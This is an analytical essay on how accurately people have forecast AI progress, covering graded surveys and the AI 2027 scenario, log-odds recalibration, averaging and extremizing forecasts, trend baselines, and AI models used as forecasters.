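The benchmark forecasts were good. Two were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. OpenAI's o3 raised the starting scores for FrontierMath and SWE-bench soon after the survey opened, which helped anyone who answered late. The Cybench forecast was the furthest off. Judging by the few dozen people who explained their answers, some hadn't extrapolated the trend, and others thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores for hacking.

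The revenue forecast was much too low. The survey had supplied an outdated figure for OpenAI, and people may have anchored on it, but that explains less than a quarter of the error. The companies' combined revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected it to double or triple, which would have taken it to $19.2 billion at most, but it grew almost fivefold. The same forecasters expected far more public concern about technology than there was.

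### Two panels that expected too little

Older forecasts were less accurate about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* grades forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that have resolved since the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Participants had given low probabilities to what AI later achieved.

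| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| The score AI reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score it reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score it reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

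On average, the superforecasters had given these outcomes a 9.7% chance and the experts 24.6%. But both groups were too optimistic about some climate technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be far cheaper by 2024 than it was, and the experts' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured from the air was 60 times the real amount. A forecaster who had learned from the AI questions to expect faster progress in every field would have made her climate forecasts even worse.

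The Institute has surveyed a second group repeatedly since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that its experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, so they answered with some care. In late 2025, the panel forecast the best AI score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

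The set contained 15 problems, so a score of 33% means the model solved five. A reader pointed out that earlier models had already solved three between them. The experts' forecasts were too low, but a test this small can't show by how much.

They may have made the same mistake again the next spring. In the survey reported in June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to predict the longest 80% time horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes. The median forecast implies a doubling about every seven months. Doubling every four months would take the record past six hours by the end of the year.

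The same panel gave the AGI dates that sceptics of short timelines like to quote, 2050 for the median expert and 2047 for the median superforecaster. The definition is demanding. A commercial system has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The dates also assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median panelist thought 80% likely. Without that assumption the experts' median would be later. They gave a conditional 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, and an overall chance of one half requires 62.5% on that conditional curve, which falls around 2057. (Combining medians like this is only approximate.)

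The panel has begun to correct its forecasts. In both 2025 and 2026, 264 of its experts and superforecasters estimated AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where credit cards are at 7 and electricity is at 8. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89.

### Grading AI 2027

People with very short timelines have mostly erred the other way. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario by giving each measurable prediction a pace. If the scenario took two months to reach some level and the real world took four, the pace was 50%. The overall pace was about 65%. At that rate, the passage from automated coding to superintelligence, which fills 2027 in the scenario, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The project expects growth in computing power and staff to slow down,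 so it moved those dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The 65% combines very different results. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, ahead of the $18 billion in the scenario. SWE-bench Verified was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 but reached only 74.5%. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 104% of the pace of a typical model run that matched the scenario, but at only 66% of the pace on the mistaken graph that the authors first published. The overall figure also depends on the averaging method. Taking the 15 individual predictions instead of the categories gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, although seven of the 15 are about computing power.

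Some of the shortfall comes from a wrong starting point. When the scenario appeared, METR hadn't yet published its trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down. The AI Futures Project explained to a reader that the authors had assumed AI was already helping researchers more than it was. Their estimate for late 2025 was about what they had assumed for the beginning of the year. This lowered the grade, but it is weak evidence of how fast AI improved during 2025. Company valuations caused a different problem because they rise in jumps. They were well behind the scenario at the first grading, but in a later comment on Second Thoughts, one of the authors thought they were about on trend.

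By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues put the overall pace at 70–90%. Part of the improvement may come from their having dropped some old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. Kokotajlo used 75%, which put the Automated Coder in mid-2027. Using 60% would have put it in early 2028. Two defensible ways of grading the same record can easily differ by those 15 percentage points, so the grade narrows the date less than its percentages suggest.

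*Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026) similarly grades a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It finds three of the essay's major predictions on track, one wrong, and four open or too early to judge. The State of AI Report, an annual review, counts 33 hits (48%), 13 partial hits and 23 misses among the 69 predictions it made from 2018 to 2025. But recalibration also requires knowing how confident the forecaster was in each prediction. A 48% hit rate suggests good calibration if the forecaster thought each prediction about 50% likely, but severe overconfidence if they were 90% sure of each.

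### A shift and a slope

The usual way to recalibrate uses log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), which is zero at 50%, negative below it and positive above it. The correction is a straight line:

corrected log-odds = a + b × stated log-odds

The shift, a, raises every probability if it is positive and lowers every probability if it is negative. The slope, b, changes how extreme the forecasts are. If a is zero, a slope below 1 pulls them towards 50%, which suits an overconfident forecaster, and a slope above 1 pushes them away from it. A statistician finds a and b by choosing the values that make the actual outcomes of the forecaster's resolved questions most probable.

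Suppose 30% of the events to which a forecaster gave a 10% chance have happened. Her odds were 1:9 and should have been 3:7, so they were too low by a factor of 27/7, or about 3.9. If her odds are too low by the same factor at every probability, she should multiply them all by that factor. An event she would have put at 20%, or odds of 1:4, then goes to 27:28, or about 49%.

Suppose she also finds that events she put at 80% happened 80% of the time. A shift alone can't fit both facts, but a line with a shift of 0.52 and a slope of 0.62 can.

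| Stated probability | Corrected by the shift alone | Corrected by shift and slope |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 30% |
| 20% | 49% | 42% |
| 50% | 79% | 63% |
| 80% | 94% | 80% |

She has evidence only about her 10% forecasts. The two corrections agree there, but they differ by 16 points at 50%. A forecaster who knows only that events she considers unlikely happen more often than she forecasts has little basis for correcting her other forecasts.

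Some people already publish corrected forecasts. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) shows "calibrated" expert probabilities beside the experts' raw medians for six events. Halstead, of the AI Futures Project, adjusted his model's forecasts by judgment in August. The model gave the Automated Coder a 70% chance by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, and he lowered these to 60% and 80% because they seemed too confident. On the log-odds scale, this correction has a slope of about 0.7 and a small downward shift. However, he was allowing for unknown errors in the model and had no resolved questions from which to estimate the size of the correction.

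Adjusting a forecast by intuition can also reintroduce the forecaster's earlier opinion. The AI Futures forecasters acknowledged that they might have chosen their model's inputs to confirm what they already believed. They tried not to look at the results before choosing the inputs, but Lifland had already seen what the simple version of the uplift method produced when he set his inputs for it.

### Averaging forecasters

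An easier way to reduce error is to combine several people's forecasts. In the 2022 tournament, the median of everyone's answers was roughly one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, so combining answers mattered much more than choosing whom to ask.

Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 20% chance, another gives it 60%, and it happens. Their squared errors are 0.64 and 0.16, which average 0.40. The average forecast, 40%, has a squared error of 0.36. The reduction of 0.04 equals the variance of the two forecasts, so averaging helps more when forecasters disagree more. But it can't remove an error they all share. If all the tournament's forecasts about AI were too low, the average was too low as well.

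When combining timelines, it is better to average the probabilities at each date than the median years. If one person gives AGI a 60% chance by 2030 and 90% by 2040, and another gives it 10% and 30%, the averages are 35% and 60%, and the combined median falls around 2036. Averaging their two medians could give a date in the 2040s or later, depending on how far past 2040 the second person's median falls.

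An average of forecasts tends to be too close to 50% when the forecasters know different things. Suppose three people start at 50% and each finds a separate piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2. Each moves to 67%, so their average is also 67%. Someone who had seen all three pieces would multiply the ratios to get 8 and move to 89%. Extremizing corrects for this by pushing the average away from 50%, usually by multiplying its log-odds by a number above 1, which in this example should be 3. Baron and colleagues (2014) gave forecasters' differing information as one of two reasons to extremize. The other is that random error can move a forecast near 0% or 100% further towards the middle than towards the nearby end.

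If the three had all read the same report, the right multiplier would be 1, and extremizing would count that report three times. AI forecasters are much closer to this case because they share so much of their evidence. Extremizing can also make a shared bias worse. The tournament's superforecasters gave the results AI actually achieved an average probability of about 10%, and doubling the log-odds would turn 10% into just over 1%. Extremizing would have helped on questions where the crowd leaned the right way, but these forecasts needed to be higher.

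### From test scores to an AGI date

A forecaster who applies a correction learned from benchmarks to her AGI timeline can move it by almost ten years without learning anything new about AGI. Suppose she gives AGI a 20% chance by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2040. The shift in the example raises these to 49% and 79%, which brings her median forward from 2040 to just after 2030.

She probably doesn't have enough evidence for so large a correction. All four of the tournament's AI outcomes happened, so if she fitted a shift to those four alone, the best fit would be infinite. More questions would help less than she might expect, because one fast year for AI makes many low forecasts wrong at once. If the errors on n questions all have a correlation of r with one another, they are worth about

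n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent questions. With a correlation of 0.3, thirty benchmark questions are worth about three, and no number of them is worth more than 3.3. (The 0.3 is illustrative, as nobody seems to have measured it for AI forecasts.) With so little evidence, she should shrink the correction towards zero. Half the shift would take her to 33% by 2030 and 66% by 2040, with a median of about 2035, and choosing a half is itself a judgement. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

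Benchmark questions might also be the wrong kind of evidence. Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who expects AGI to take decades, differ largely over how much benchmarks reveal about progress towards it, so Erdil could predict next year's scores perfectly and keep his timeline. So far, a good record on near-term questions is poor evidence that someone has the right AGI date. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than the others did, but the two groups were about equally accurate over the whole survey. The small difference favoured people with longer timelines and wasn't statistically significant. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-run questions was also almost uncorrelated with their views on existential risk.

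A correction can also go out of date. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander graded a 2016 survey in which 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. By his rough count, they put six milestones too early and six too late, so a reader would have had no reason to correct them in either direction. When Katja Grace's team put the same questions to a mostly different group of researchers in 2022, the answers were much worse. Nine milestones came earlier than predicted and none later, and the researchers had given eight of those nine less than a 10% chance of coming so early. Some of the milestones, including winning at poker, had already been reached when the survey went out.

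Alexander thinks many researchers named whatever number of years sounded reasonable for a task of that difficulty. This caused little error in 2016, when the tasks that sounded moderately hard were several years away. By 2022, some of those tasks were months away, yet the typical predicted date had moved three years later since the 2016 survey.

Someone who had learned from 2022 to expect everything sooner would have overshot on some of the 2025 questions. Raising the AI Digest group's forecasts would have improved those for Cybench and OSWorld, but worsened the one for SWE-bench and the nearly exact ones for RE-Bench and FrontierMath. The groups also differed, since many in the AI Digest survey already had short timelines and didn't need to shorten them. That is another reason not to apply a correction based on someone else's record.

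Lifland's own forecasts are a more direct example. In 2025, the AI 2027 timelines model forecast a superhuman coder in December 2028, but he chose 2030 because the model might contain unknown mistakes. By August 2026, he thought the later date looked more accurate, so he lengthened the new model's forecast too, again to allow for unknown mistakes, though by less. Three months later, METR's report persuaded him that AI would probably automate AI research in 2027. If he is right this time, the correction that had improved his 2025 forecast moved his August 2026 forecast in the wrong direction. Other well-known forecasters made the same reversal between 2025 and 2026. Anyone who judged their own bias from early 2025 and fully corrected for it would have improved their forecasts in only one of those two years.

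### Which baseline is the cautious one

A forecaster who doesn't trust her own record can fall back on a baseline, but people disagree about which baseline is cautious. Many would choose a survey of experts, whose AGI dates tend to be late. In *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, Schubert (2026) argues that a cautious person should now start from measured trends. He grants that sceptics were once partly right to call short timelines speculative. Cotra's 2020 Bio Anchors report, for example, relied on a debatable comparison between computers and the human brain, and its estimates varied by decades. He thinks METR's time horizons require fewer assumptions, and revenue fewer still, since customers presumably know whether the product is useful to them. On this view, anyone with a very long timeline is predicting that strong trends will break and has to explain why.

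Schubert gives surveys less weight because the respondents may not have thought the question through. Economists in one Forecasting Research Institute survey expected growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050, even in a scenario where AI outperforms top humans at research, coding and leadership by 2030. They also expected 55% of adults to be in the labour force, compared with about 61% now. Schubert calls that a slight fall, but a commenter, Jacob Peacock, pointed out that the American rate has stayed between 58% and 67% since the 1940s and that even Covid lowered it by only about three points. The economists were therefore predicting a rate lower than any in that period, though the fall they predicted may still be too small for the scenario.

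Sceptics also criticise the surveys. The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's …* objects that one question made respondents choose between slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, with no option to reject all three.

The best objection to Schubert came from another commenter, Yarrow Bouchard, who argued that a trend is worth little without an account of what causes it and why the cause will last. Bouchard argued that three years of gains aren't enough reason to buy a share, and that extrapolating the number of blades on razors would once have predicted a 14-bladed one. Bouchard also thought that useful but narrow AI could explain the revenue. Josh You of Epoch AI replied that fast-growing software companies usually slow down as they get bigger, whereas Anthropic had tripled its revenue in a single quarter, from a base of billions. He didn't expect that to continue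 for long and didn't think it proved that transformative AI was imminent, but he found it "strongly suggestive".

The graded forecasts give Schubert some support on short-run questions. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that extended the current trend, and the crowd's median didn't clearly beat it either. This was partly because many of the questions concerned rare events or things that change slowly, where simple rules do well. In the 2025 survey, the Cybench forecast was too low partly because some forecasters ignored the trend. Forecasters who predicted that revenue would triple again because it had been tripling were also far too low. For next year's test scores, the trend is a sensible default, and a forecaster who expects less should have a specific reason.

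It is a much less complete guide to AGI because nobody knows what time horizon AGI requires, and because Bouchard's question about causes matters more the further we extrapolate the trend.

### Training, and AI models as forecasters

Training can reduce errors before they need correcting. The Good Judgment Project, a team led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, randomly assigned some participants in its world-politics tournament to a course that taught them to ask how often similar events had happened, consult statistical models and examine their past mistakes. Chang and colleagues (2016) found that the course took less than an hour and improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% compared with no training, over four years of the tournament. The skill of the best forecasters also seems to last. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* cites Mellers and colleagues (2015) for the finding that superforecasters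 stayed accurate over several years.

Forecasting from how often similar events have happened may work less well for AI than for geopolitics, because so much depends on which events count as similar. Superforecasters are best known for using such comparisons, and in the 2022 tournament they underestimated AI progress more than the experts did. Alexander also reports an analysis of 1,373 resolved questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. The crowd beat a simple statistical rule by a score difference of 1.25 over all the questions and 0.88 on the AI questions. The margin on AI may be smaller only because those questions were harder.

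Forecasters can now also consult AI models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the best AI systems are statistically level with superforecasters on that benchmark. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that professional forecasters beat bots in Metaculus's live contests in all four quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025. Metaculus's leaderboard still ranked the professionals above every individual bot.

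These models may be especially bad at forecasting scientific progress. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested six of them on 4,760 advances published between January 2024 and March 2026. The models were good at picking the method behind an advance from four options, and GPT-5.4 was right 79% of the time. But none did much better than a coin flip at predicting whether a described advance would happen by a given date, and always answering "no" would have beaten them all. They were also overconfident and dated advances too late, by an average of 9.5 months for GPT-5.4 and almost three years for the older GPT-4o.

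The lateness is partly a product of the test. Every advance on the list had happened by March 2026, so a forecaster who sensibly allowed for later dates could be years too late but only slightly too early. Even so, someone who asks a chatbot to check her timeline shouldn't treat the answer as an unbiased second opinion. It may not be independent either, because the model was probably trained on the same forecasts she has read. She may also be getting such opinions without asking for them, since RAND disclosed that language models, directed by its researchers, did the main drafting of its review of AGI forecasting.
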